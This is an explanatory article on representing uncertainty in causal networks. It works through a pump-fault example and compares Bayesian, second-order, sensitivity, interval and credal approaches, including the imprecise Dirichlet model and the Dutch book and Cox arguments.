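# Causal networks under uncertainty: Bayesian, interval, credal, Dempster-Shafer, fuzzy and subjective-logic approaches compared

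## What a causal network is and where its numbers come from

A causal network is a diagram of causes and effects, with numbers that express how strongly each cause acts. Each variable in the problem, such as whether a machine part is faulty or a patient has a tumour, is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to the things it directly affects. Analysts use these networks to predict the effects of a known cause and to infer the probable cause of an observed effect. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, lists applications in fields including ecology, finance, marine safety, aviation and nuclear power. The most common kind, the Bayesian network, has one exact probability for every entry in its probability tables. Other kinds use intervals, sets of probabilities, or degrees of belief or possibility, because the people who build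 networks often lack the evidence for an exact figure.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

The graph must have no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The nodes whose arrows point into a variable are its direct causes, often called its parents. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its states for each combination of states of its direct causes. A variable with no causes in the graph needs only one probability distribution.

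An invented example has two variables, whether a pump has a fault (F) and whether it leaks (L), with one arrow from F to L. Inspectors opened 8 pumps in the field and found the fault in 1. On a test rig, engineers deliberately introduced the fault and ran the pump 8 times, and it leaked in 6 runs. Without the fault, it leaked in 1 of 18 runs.

| Entry | Evidence | Raw proportion |
|---|---|---|
| P(F) | 1 of 8 inspected pumps | 0.125 |
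| P(L given F) | 6 of 8 rig runs with the fault | 0.75 |
| P(L given no F) | 1 of 18 rig runs without it | 0.056 |

An operator would want to know how probable a leak is, and how probable a fault is once a leak has appeared.

The tables together fix the probability of every complete state of affairs, through the product formula

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

where the bar means "given". For the pump this is only P(F, L) = P(F) × P(L | F). The formula rests on an assumption of independence: once the direct causes of a variable are known, nothing else except its own effects, near or remote, carries further information about it.

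That assumption greatly reduces how many numbers a network needs. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives the example of a Mr Holmes, whose neighbours Watson and Mrs Gibbons may telephone to report that his burglar alarm is sounding. A burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm, and an earthquake would probably make the radio news. An unrestricted joint distribution over these six yes-or-no variables takes 63 numbers, while Heckerman's network takes 12. The network has no arrow from the burglary to Watson's call because, once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, the burglary makes no further difference to whether Watson calls.

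The tables can still grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable needs four entries if it has two yes-or-no causes and 1,024 if it has ten. A three-state variable with two three-state causes needs 18.

### Reasoning forward and backward

Forward reasoning, from cause to effect, is a matter of adding up. A leak can come with a fault or without one, so

P(L) = P(L | F) P(F) + P(L | no F) P(no F)

With the raw proportions this is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.056 × 0.875, or about 0.14. Backward reasoning, from effect to cause, needs Bayes' theorem:

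P(F | L) = P(L | F) P(F) / P(L)

which gives about 0.66. This is perhaps easier to see in whole pumps. Of 1,000 pumps, 125 would have the fault and some 94 of those would leak; of the 875 sound ones, about 49 would leak. So 94 of the 143 leaking pumps are faulty. (Raw proportions are only one way of turning counts into probabilities, and with counts this small not an obviously good one.)

Heckerman cites work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showing that people usually prefer to judge the chance of an effect given its cause, rather than the reverse. Physicians, for example, would rather estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how often patients with the symptom have the disease. The decision analyst Max Henrion's explanation is that the first figure reflects a stable property of the disease, whereas the second also depends on how common that disease and other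 possible causes of the symptom are. Similarly, in a fleet where only 1 pump in 100 has the fault, the rig figures can stay the same, but the probability of a fault given a leak drops from 0.66 to 0.12.

Backward reasoning can also make independent causes dependent. In the alarm example, burglary and earthquake start out independent, with no arrow between them, and become dependent only because Holmes has evidence of an effect they share. Heckerman sets the probability of a burglary at 0.0001 before anyone telephones. Multiplying out the tables shows that the two calls raise it to about 0.0016. If Holmes then hears a newscast about an earthquake, it falls to about 0.0006, since the earthquake would account for the alarm.

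### What makes the network causal

This arithmetic does not require the arrows to be causal. If we draw the pump network's arrow from leak to fault and fill in P(L) and P(F | L), we get the same joint distribution. Heckerman treats this as a convenience, because someone who would rather estimate the chance of an earthquake given a newscast can reverse that arrow. It also means that data alone often cannot determine an arrow's direction. For example, a chain in which A causes B and B causes C implies the same independences as a fork in which B causes both A and C.

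A causal network also describes what happens when somebody acts. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts the arrows into it. Plugging the leak does not remove the fault, but repairing the fault changes the chance of a leak, and only the graph with the arrow from F to L predicts both effects correctly. The rig runs were interventions because the engineers put the fault in themselves, while the field inspection was observation.

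### Chance and lack of knowledge

The figure 0.75 involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the world. A faulty pump sometimes leaks and sometimes stays dry, and repeating the test will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce. We don't know that the long-run rate is 0.75, because six leaks in eight runs would be unsurprising if the true rate were 0.5 or 0.9. Sixty leaks in eighty runs would give the same 0.75 with much less epistemic uncertainty.

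Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, assign aleatory uncertainty to the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty to the observer. In their example, a structure's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and its load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so the probability of failure is 0.0027. This probability is a single number only if the averages and standard deviations are known exactly; otherwise it varies with them. Li and colleagues complain that engineers still mix the two kinds of uncertainty in their calculations.

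The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of choice, though. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009) counts an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it. An engineer who measured seal wear before every run might find out why the two faulty runs stayed dry, and some of what had been put down to chance would then turn out to be ignorance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) draws the boundary the same way and adds a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables, the categories and the type of model are adequate.

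For a risk analyst, these doubts usually come from gaps in the material, starting with too little data. Rohmer points out that estimating probabilities by proportions fails for combinations of causes that rarely appear in the records. This problem is common with rare diseases and accidents, and it gets worse as the tables grow. The analyst then turns to experts, who tend to answer in words ("it leaks quite often") and disagree. One fitter may think the fault nearly always causes a leak, while another may have seen faulty pumps run for years without leaking. There may also be an unrecorded common cause, such as gritty water that damages the bearing and wears the seal, in which case the rig results may not carry over to the field. The graph itself may be wrong if, for example, water from a leaking seal gets into the bearing and produces the fault. Like much of the literature on networks, Rohmer's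 review takes the graph as given and deals only with the tables.

In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) found that many established risk assessment methods reduce such gaps to single probability estimates, which leave out the range of plausible values and the assumptions behind the estimates. They distinguish ordinary epistemic uncertainty from ignorance, where not even a plausible range is available.

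### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent had worked on the estimate as a member of the Board of National Estimates. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent replied that his own were about 65-35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the diplomats had assumed. He then asked the other members of the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

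*30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) redraws the reasoning in the estimate as a causal graph, with arrows from a possible change of regime in Yugoslavia to a Soviet decision to invade, and from that decision to an attack. It gives the probability of an attack as the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. A Bayesian network would need a single number there, and choosing 0.5 or 0.65 would conceal how little the Board had agreed on. The interval is less misleading, but it doesn't show whether the range comes from one expert who cannot give a number or from several who disagree. By Kent's account, the Board's members disagreed, and each had particular odds in mind rather than "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8".

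Kent's own remedy was a fixed vocabulary, in which "probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" meant 93, give or take about 6. The vocabulary also needed a term for not knowing the odds, so he reserved "possible", without adjectives, for things that could happen but for which the evidence supported no odds.

### The dispute of the 1980s

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they began to build expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a case. The best known was MYCIN, which was designed to diagnose and treat meningitis and blood infections. In the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan gave its rules certainty factors, numbers between −1 and 1 that show how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in a hypothesis. They wanted to avoid the simplified probability models then common in medical programs, which treated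 diseases as mutually exclusive and symptoms as independent given the disease.

Certainty factors are easy to combine. If Watson's call supports "alarm" with 0.5 and Mrs Gibbons's with 0.9, the two together give 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If "alarm" supports "burglary" with 0.99, the calls support "burglary" with 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. On this chain the answer matches the Bayesian network, in which the same calls multiply the odds of a burglary about sixteenfold, a ratio that Heckerman's formula converts to a certainty factor of 0.94. But the method fails with the newscast, which raises belief in an earthquake and therefore in the alarm. The rule from alarm to burglary then raises belief in a burglary, when it should fall.

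The definition was also flawed because the result could depend on the order in which evidence was applied. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013, first presented at a 1985 workshop), Heckerman starts with a hypothesis of probability 0.4 and applies the original definition to two pieces of evidence with factors 0.7 and −0.5. The final probability is 0.41 in that order and 0.76 in the opposite order.

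By then the dispute was about probability itself. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) dismissed the rival schemes as unnecessary because "probability is all that is needed". *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (1985), by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, replied that probability lacked the means to express a statement like "it is very likely that Mary is young", in which both "likely" and "young" are vague. Glenn Shafer's *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (1985) compared Bayesian probability with the theory of belief functions and traced belief-function arguments back to the seventeenth century. *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), by the statistician Dennis Lindley, answered with the challenge that anything the alternatives could do, probability could do better.

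Nilsson, in *Questions and Answers*, describes how Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, noticed that human readers combine inference from expectations down to the text with inference from the text up, and that certainty factors could not support inference in both directions. Pearl looked for a purely Bayesian method that could, and found that representing the independence between variables in a graph made the calculation manageable. Shortliffe came to accept much of this, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman conclude that such networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

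Mauá and Cozman judge that the debate largely favoured probability over improvised rules. It did not settle what to write in a table when the evidence does not support a single number, and by the early 1990s researchers were putting less precise quantities into the same graphs. Most of these quantities were older than the debate, as the timeline in Cuzzolin (2021), *Uncertainty measures*, shows. Interval probabilities, which go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921, replace each entry with a lower and an upper bound. Credal networks allow a set of distributions, an idea Isaac Levi put forward in 1980. Belief functions, developed by Arthur Dempster in 1967 and Shafer in 1976, assign weight to sets of states, so evidence can support "fault or no fault" without dividing that support between the two. Fuzzy methods, from Zadeh's 1965 paper, let a quantity like "about 0.7" cover a range of values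 to differing degrees. The possibility theory of Didier Dubois and Henri Prade (1985) grades how compatible each state is with the evidence. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed later, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds a base rate for converting the uncertainty back into probability.

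## Bayesian networks: a single probability for each entry

The exact probabilities in a Bayesian network's tables can come from records, from experts, or from a formula that computes most of the entries. Some builders also keep a distribution for each probability to show how precisely the evidence determines it.

### Filling the tables

Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the number of figures a table needs as

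(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (s − 1)

where s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of states of the n direct causes and s is the number of states of the variable itself. The last factor is s − 1 because each row sums to 1, so its final entry comes free. Every extra yes-or-no cause therefore doubles the table, and every extra three-state cause triples it.

With enough records, a builder can use raw proportions, as in the first calculation for the pump. Drury and colleagues test their methods on a cardiovascular disease network whose builders started with almost a million health assessments of Spanish workers. After cleaning, 205,087 records remained, and the builders reported no clear shortage of data. Few risk analysts have that many records. Ten yes-or-no causes produce 1,024 rows, so even 10,000 records would average only about ten per row.

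The usual remedy is to begin with a prior distribution for each row and update it with the records. The standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α for each state of the variable. (With two states it becomes the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β).) These numbers behave like counts of imaginary earlier observations. If the variable then takes state i in nᵢ of N records, the builder adds nᵢ to αᵢ, and the mean of the updated distribution is

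(αᵢ + nᵢ) / (α₁ + … + αₖ + N)

for a variable with k states. Setting every α to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every possible value of the probability starts out equally likely.

An expert can supply the prior instead. Suppose a fitter puts the chance that a faulty pump leaks at 0.9. If the builder gives that opinion the weight of one rig run, the prior is Beta(0.9, 0.1), and the 6 leaks in 8 runs bring the estimate to 6.9/9, or 0.77. If the opinion has the weight of ten runs, the estimate is 15/18, or 0.83. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* uses a weight of one data point for some variables that could not be observed directly. Experts wrote the whole table for a child's susceptibility to severe illness, which the data did not record.

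Rohmer reports computer experiments on twelve public networks in which Dirichlet priors beat raw frequencies when there were only about 50 records. Expert rankings, such as "a leak is more likely with the fault than without it", improved the results further, even when some were wrong.

Many networks depend on experts for much more than a prior. Drury and colleagues cite a review of environmental risk models in which 18 of 69 relied on expert judgement alone and another 41 combined it with data. To limit bias, analysts can follow a structured protocol such as IDEA, in which each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the evidence with the others and revises the estimate in private, and the analyst then pools the answers. These protocols are slow, and they don't reduce the number of probabilities the experts must supply. According to *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*,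 only about half of the papers that took probabilities from experts described the procedure.

### The noisy-OR

A builder can avoid most of the table by assuming that each cause is able to produce the effect by itself, and that the causes succeed or fail independently of one another. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. If cause i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and something outside the graph produces the effect with probability p₀, then

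P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

with one factor for each cause that is present. This is the noisy-OR. (Engineers call the version with p₀ "leaky", which has nothing to do with pumps.)

Suppose a pump leaks with probability 0.1 without a certain fault and 0.7 with it. The 0.7 includes leaks that would have happened anyway, so the probability p₁ that the fault itself causes a leak satisfies 0.7 = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − p₁), which gives p₁ ≈ 0.67. If excess pressure is a second cause, and itself causes a leak with probability 0.5, then a faulty pump under excess pressure leaks with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85, which can be calculated without testing the two causes together.

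| Yes-or-no causes | Full table | Leaky noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

An extended form of the noisy-OR covers variables with more than two states. In one example in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013), it replaces 54 figures with 10. In another, the noisy-OR gave almost the same table as an expert had produced by assessing all eight combinations of three causes.

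The assumption fails when causes interact, as when a seal gives way only under heat and vibration together. Rohmer describes a study of three existing networks in which the extended form fitted up to half of the tables in two of them. That is a good rate for such a crude formula, but many tables still did not fit. Other studies in Rohmer's review found that careless use of the formula can shift a network's answers considerably, especially when the unobserved causes have lopsided probabilities.

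### The pump with a uniform prior

For a yes-or-no entry, the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which amounts to one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no". Adding the pump's counts gives the following.

| Entry | Evidence | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(F) | 1 of 8 | Beta(2, 8) | 0.2 | 0.121 |
| P(L given F) | 6 of 8 | Beta(7, 3) | 0.7 | 0.138 |
| P(L given no F) | 1 of 18 | Beta(2, 18) | 0.1 | 0.065 |

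An ordinary Bayesian network keeps only the means:

P(L) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22

P(F | L) = 0.14 / 0.22 = 0.636

The raw proportions gave 0.14 and 0.66, so the prior has raised the probability of a leak by more than half and hardly touched the probability of a fault given a leak. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common prior, would give 0.19 and 0.65. With so few observations, an operator who budgets for leaks is leaning heavily on the choice of prior, whereas a mechanic who wants to know whether a leaking pump has the fault is not. (Some builders enter the most probable value of each distribution instead of the mean. Under a uniform prior that is just the raw proportion again.)

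### Keeping the uncertainty about the entries

Ordinary inference treats the means as exact. A second-order Bayesian network, of the kind that *SOLBP* (2022) describes, keeps the whole distribution for each entry and works out a distribution for the answer. Write θ for the fault rate, a for the leak rate with the fault and b for the leak rate without it. The overall leak rate is θa + (1 − θ)b. If the three are independent, its mean is 0.22 and its variance is

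Var(θ)(0.7 − 0.1)² + 0.2² Var(a) + 0.8² Var(b) + Var(θ)(Var(a) + Var(b))

= 0.00524 + 0.00076 + 0.00274 + 0.00034 = 0.00908

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.095. The largest term comes from the fault rate, so the operator would learn most from opening more pumps in the field. Enough inspections to cut the variance of θ to a tenth of its current value would lower the standard deviation to 0.064. The same cut in the variance of a, through more rig runs with the fault, would lower it only to 0.090.

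Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda (2026), in *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach*, do this for whole networks. On 70 published networks with between 3 and 122 yes-or-no variables, the variance calculation took at most 0.025 seconds once the network was in a suitable form. In a network about algae, the probability of one chlorophyll state had a mean of 0.528 and a standard deviation of 0.062, too wide to settle a decision that turned on whether it was below 0.55. They then cut the variance of each of the 43 entries in turn. The cut that helped most was in the table of a different variable, which they could not have known without doing the calculation. (They had assumed the same modest amount of evidence behind every entry, so the example illustrates the method and is no guide to the algae.)

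The uncertainty need not grow as the calculation moves down a chain. *Investigation of Variances in Belief Networks* (2013) proves that, with Beta distributions, the variance of a variable's probability before any evidence never exceeds the largest variance in that variable's own table. The pump's 0.095 is indeed below 0.138. Backward reasoning is harder, and Nakamura and colleagues offer only an approximate formula for it. For the pump, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.24 around the 0.636.

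A second-order network distinguishes a probability of 0.5 based on a thousand trials from one based on no knowledge. Critics of Bayesian methods have long complained that a single probability hides this difference. A pump type that leaked in 500 of 1,000 runs has the distribution Beta(501, 501), with a standard deviation of 0.016, while an untested type has Beta(1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.29. One further leak raises the leak probability from 0.5 to 0.5005 for the tested type and to 0.67 for the untested one. The spread also affects predictions about several pumps at once. Two pumps from the example fleet both leak with probability 0.057, instead of 0.22 × 0.22 = 0.048, because they share the same unknown rates.

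For a decision about a single pump, though, the spread makes no difference. Someone who maximises expected gain acts on 0.22 whether the standard deviation is 0.095 or 0.001, so a critic may feel that the complaint still stands. The method also needs an exact prior for each entry, so the analyst must now be precise about a distribution instead of a single probability. Whether a uniform prior represents ignorance is also debatable. Rohmer objects that when the figures come from experts, there are no data from which to infer a distribution. The analyst has to assume the Beta shape, which can make the knowledge look more refined than it is.

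The calculation above also assumes that the entries are independent. If the test rig shakes the pumps harder than a real installation does, both leak rates are too high, and the calculation doesn't allow for that shared error. It also doesn't allow for a mistake in the graph.

### Sensitivity analysis

Without any distributions, a builder can still vary an entry and watch the answer. Any probability that a discrete network yields is a ratio of two straight-line functions of a single entry x, provided the other entries stay fixed:

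f(x) = (c₁x + c₂) / (c₃x + c₄)

The probability of a fault given a leak is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.8x), where x is the leak rate of sound pumps. It equals 0.78 at x = 0.05, 0.64 at 0.1 and 0.47 at 0.2, so a small error in x can change the result considerably. Rohmer describes a similar medical case, in which the probability of a brain tumour in a patient with raised serum calcium but no coma depends on how often raised calcium causes a coma when there is no tumour. With that entry at its original value of 0.8, the probability of a tumour is 0.13. At 0.95 it would be 0.375.

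The method is simple and helps the builder see where more care would be most useful. Its main weakness is that it is local, since it varies one entry while holding the rest at values that may also be wrong. Builders can vary two or more together, but the work soon becomes unmanageable. The slope of the curve also doesn't measure how uncertain the entry is. The pump's overall leak rate is most sensitive to the leak rate of sound pumps (a slope of 0.8, against 0.6 for the fault rate), yet the fault rate contributes more of the variance because there is less evidence for it. Variance-based methods, which change all the entries at once, avoid both problems but again require a distribution on each entry.

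### The case for a single number

The oldest argument that degrees of belief should be probabilities is about betting, and goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Suppose a fitter will buy or sell, at 22p, a ticket that pays £1 if the pump leaks and, at 60p, a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker buys one of each for 82p. One ticket must pay out, so the fitter loses 18p whether or not the pump leaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose prices obey the rules.

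The theorems are about prices, and applying them to beliefs takes further premises. One is that a person who believes a claim to degree p should be willing to buy or sell the ticket at p. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, calls the insistence on a single price for both the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. If you are told nothing about an urn of coloured balls, you have no reason to choose any particular price for a ticket on "the first ball will be red". You could offer to buy the ticket at 10 pence and to sell it only at 60 pence, and a bookmaker could not guarantee you a loss.

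The argument also assumes that prices add, so a person who would pay x for one bet and y for another should pay x + y for the pair. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls this the Package Principle. The encyclopedia entry gives a counterexample in which a person has four dollars and needs two for the bus. That person might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both. Defenders can restate the bets in units of utility instead of money, but then they must assume that utilities add.

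Finally, the argument works only if it is irrational to leave oneself open to a sure loss. But a person can refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker who would exploit the faulty prices, and the same prices would guarantee a profit if the bets were reversed. The usual reply is that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency in how the person values things. That is a better argument, but it still depends on the person having one fair price for every bet.

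R. T. Cox's theorem of 1946 does without betting. Cox started from a degree of belief in a claim, given some evidence, and required three things of it:

1. It is a real number.
2. The belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A.
3. The belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in A and the belief in B once A is given.

Cox concluded that any such system is probability on some other scale. Engineers still rely on this result. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) uses it to justify treating probability as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths.

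In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern finds the requirements about "not" and "and" very reasonable for anyone who accepts representing a degree of belief by a real number. Using a real number is the strong assumption, because it requires people to be able to compare the likelihood of any two claims. Supporters of belief functions also reject the requirement about "not A". They hold that evidence supporting "fault" to degree 0.2 may support "no fault" to degree 0.3, or not at all.

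The mathematics also has a gap. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade found a system that meets all three requirements but is not probability on any scale. Its belief in "A and B" is the smaller of two beliefs. In 1999 Halpern found another, with a smooth rule for "and". Both systems have finitely many possible states. A rigorous proof by Jeff Paris requires beliefs arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1, which is impossible in the pump network because it has only four complete states. Adding infinitely many coin tosses to the problem fixes this, but, as Halpern points out, it also requires beliefs about those irrelevant events. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) derives a similar theorem from properties of ordinary logic.

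So the betting argument and Cox's theorem both support much the same conclusion, that if you attach one number to each claim, the numbers should be probabilities. Neither gives much reason to use one number per claim, since both assume this.

Lindley held that probability was adequate for every problem involving uncertainty, and supported this challenge to rival methods with examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions. Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter quote the claim in *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for knowledge-based fault diagnosis* (2017), but conclude that the best method depends on the problem and on what the user needs from the answer. Walley rates the Bayesian theory highly for its clear interpretation and consistent rules, but poorly for its handling of imprecise evidence and the number of exact judgements it requires. Walley notes that a builder who supplies too few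 judgements gets only upper and lower bounds on the probabilities of interest, while one who supplies more than enough will typically find that they contradict one another.

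## Interval probabilities and credal networks

An analyst who cannot justify a single probability for a table entry can give a lower and an upper probability instead, like the person in Walley's urn example who bought a ticket at 10 pence and sold it only at 60. The network then returns a lower and an upper probability for each question. The calculation needs more care than in a Bayesian network and can be very slow in large networks.

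### Intervals, credal sets and lower previsions

An interval model gives each state of a variable a lower and an upper probability bound. A credal set is a set of probability distributions over the states. Researchers usually take it to be closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. Imprecise probability is the general theory that covers both. Walley built that theory on lower previsions. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price a person would pay for it. For a ticket that pays £1 if the pump leaks, that price in pounds is the lower probability of a leak. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* explains that closed convex credal sets and lower previsions are equivalent, because each can be derived from the other.

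Not every list of bounds makes sense. Suppose a fitter distinguishes dry, dripping and gushing pumps and gives them probabilities of 0.6 to 0.9, 0.05 to 0.2 and 0 to 0.1. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, list three conditions for such bounds to be coherent:

1. The lower bounds add up to at most 1, and the upper bounds to at least 1.
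2. Each lower bound is at least 1 minus the sum of the other upper bounds.
3. Each upper bound is at most 1 minus the sum of the other lower bounds.

The fitter's bounds break condition 2. Drips and gushes together have a probability of at most 0.3, so a dry pump must have a probability of at least 0.7, and no distribution within the bounds attains the stated minimum of 0.6. Raising that minimum to 0.7 fixes the problem without excluding any distribution the original bounds allowed. Breaking condition 1 is worse, because no distribution fits the bounds and a bookmaker could guarantee a loss for anyone who bets according to them.

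Suppose the fitter gives no numbers and says only that "dry" is at least as probable as "drip", and "drip" at least as probable as "gush". These constraints define a credal set, and Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014) use the same ones as an example in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks*. The set's corners, meaning the members that are not mixtures of other members, are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The tightest intervals around the set are therefore 1/3 to 1 for dry, 0 to 1/2 for drip and 0 to 1/3 for gush. But these intervals also allow (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), in which a drip is more probable than a dry pump, and the fitter had ruled that out. In *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks*, Marchetti and Antonucci (2018) call the larger set defined by the intervals the "shadow" of the original set.

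A gamble that pays £1 if the pump is dry and loses £1 if it drips has an expected value of at least zero under the fitter's statement, but it could be as low as minus 17 pence under the intervals.

The distinction disappears for a variable with two states, because every closed convex credal set is then a single interval. The pump network has only two-state variables, so three intervals describe it completely.

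### Intervals from counts

The usual way to get intervals from records is Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. It starts from the Dirichlet prior of the Bayesian method and writes each imaginary count α as s × t, where s is the total number of imaginary observations and t is the share that goes to the state in question. If the state occurs k times in N records, the mean of the updated distribution is (k + st) / (N + s). A Bayesian has to choose t. The imprecise model allows every t between 0 and 1, so the probability runs from

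k / (N + s) to (k + s) / (N + s)

For the pump this gives the following.

| Entry | Evidence | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(F) | 1 of 8 | 0.111 to 0.222 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| P(L given F) | 6 of 8 | 0.667 to 0.778 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| P(L given no F) | 1 of 18 | 0.053 to 0.105 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The width of the interval is s / (N + s), which depends on the number of observations but not on their outcomes. With s = 2, a pump type that leaked in 500 of 1,000 runs gets the interval 0.499 to 0.501. An untested type gets 0 to 1, which is called vacuous because it conveys no information.

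Allowing every t also removes the uniform prior's awkward dependence on how the analyst groups events into classes, which Hutter (2009) points out in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. Suppose the inspectors had recorded "bearing fault" and "seal fault" separately. The uniform prior would then contain three imaginary pumps, two of them faulty, and the probability of a fault would be 3/11, or 0.27, instead of 0.2, even though the inspected pumps are the same. The imprecise model gives 0.1 to 0.3 under either grouping.

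The analyst still has to choose s, and Hutter reports that Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. For a two-state variable, the uniform prior has s = 2 and Beta(0.5, 0.5) has s = 1. An interval with s = 2 therefore contains the estimates from both priors, as well as the raw proportion.

That range may be too narrow for rare events. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, study accidents in which several redundant components fail together. Their example is a system with four such components and 36 recorded failure events. One component failed in 35 of the events, two failed in the other, and none involved three or four. The estimated share of failures that involve exactly three components is 0.025 under a uniform prior and 0.003 under a prior built around the analyst's expectations. They call this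 variation "somewhat alarming" and replace the single prior with a set of priors.

They find values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable. One way to see why is that s also controls how quickly the model learns, because the prior and the data have equal weight once N = s. Suppose an analyst puts the share of triple failures at no more than 0.015. With s = 2, two failure events that aren't triples would halve that bound. That seems much too quick, since two events would almost always include no triples anyway. With s = 10, halving the bound takes ten such events.

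Experts can also supply the bounds directly. *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Antonucci, 2008) describes a network that identifies intruders in a no-fly area from several sensors. A television camera can mistake a light aircraft for a glider or business jet, but not for a helicopter or balloon, which look too different. Each possible confusion gets a probability between 0 and 0.1 rather than an exact value, as does the possibility that the camera returns nothing. In their survey *Thirty years of credal networks*, Mauá and Cozman (2020) argue that asking less of experts in this way makes the resulting recommendations more credible.

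### Passing the intervals through the pump network

With θ again standing for the fault rate, and a and b for the leak rates with and without the fault, the probability of a leak is aθ + b(1 − θ). It is tempting to replace each term with its interval, so that θ runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and 1 − θ from 0.7 to 0.9:

lower: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.095

upper: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.375

The lower line takes θ = 0.1 in its first product and θ = 0.3 in its second, and no fleet has both fault rates at once. The proper calculation considers only complete Bayesian networks, each with one value for θ, one for a and one for b, and looks for the lowest and highest answers among them. Since the formula can also be written b + θ(a − b), and a is larger than b throughout, the answer rises with all three quantities. The extremes are then

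lower: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.105

upper: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.345

The carelessly computed interval of 0.095 to 0.375 contains the correct one, so it is too wide but not false. The loss of precision is small in a two-node network but can build up at every step of a longer chain.

Backward reasoning needs the extremes in a different combination. The probability of a fault given a leak is aθ / (aθ + b(1 − θ)), which rises with θ and a but falls as b rises, because leaks from sound pumps make a leak weaker evidence of a fault. The lowest value therefore needs b at its upper end:

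lower: 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.15 × 0.9) = 0.308

upper: 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.873

So the network with the lowest probability of a leak is not the one with the lowest probability of a fault given a leak. A program that keeps only the intervals for "fault and leak" (0.06 to 0.24) and "leak" (0.105 to 0.345) and divides the first by the second gets 0.17 to 2.29, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

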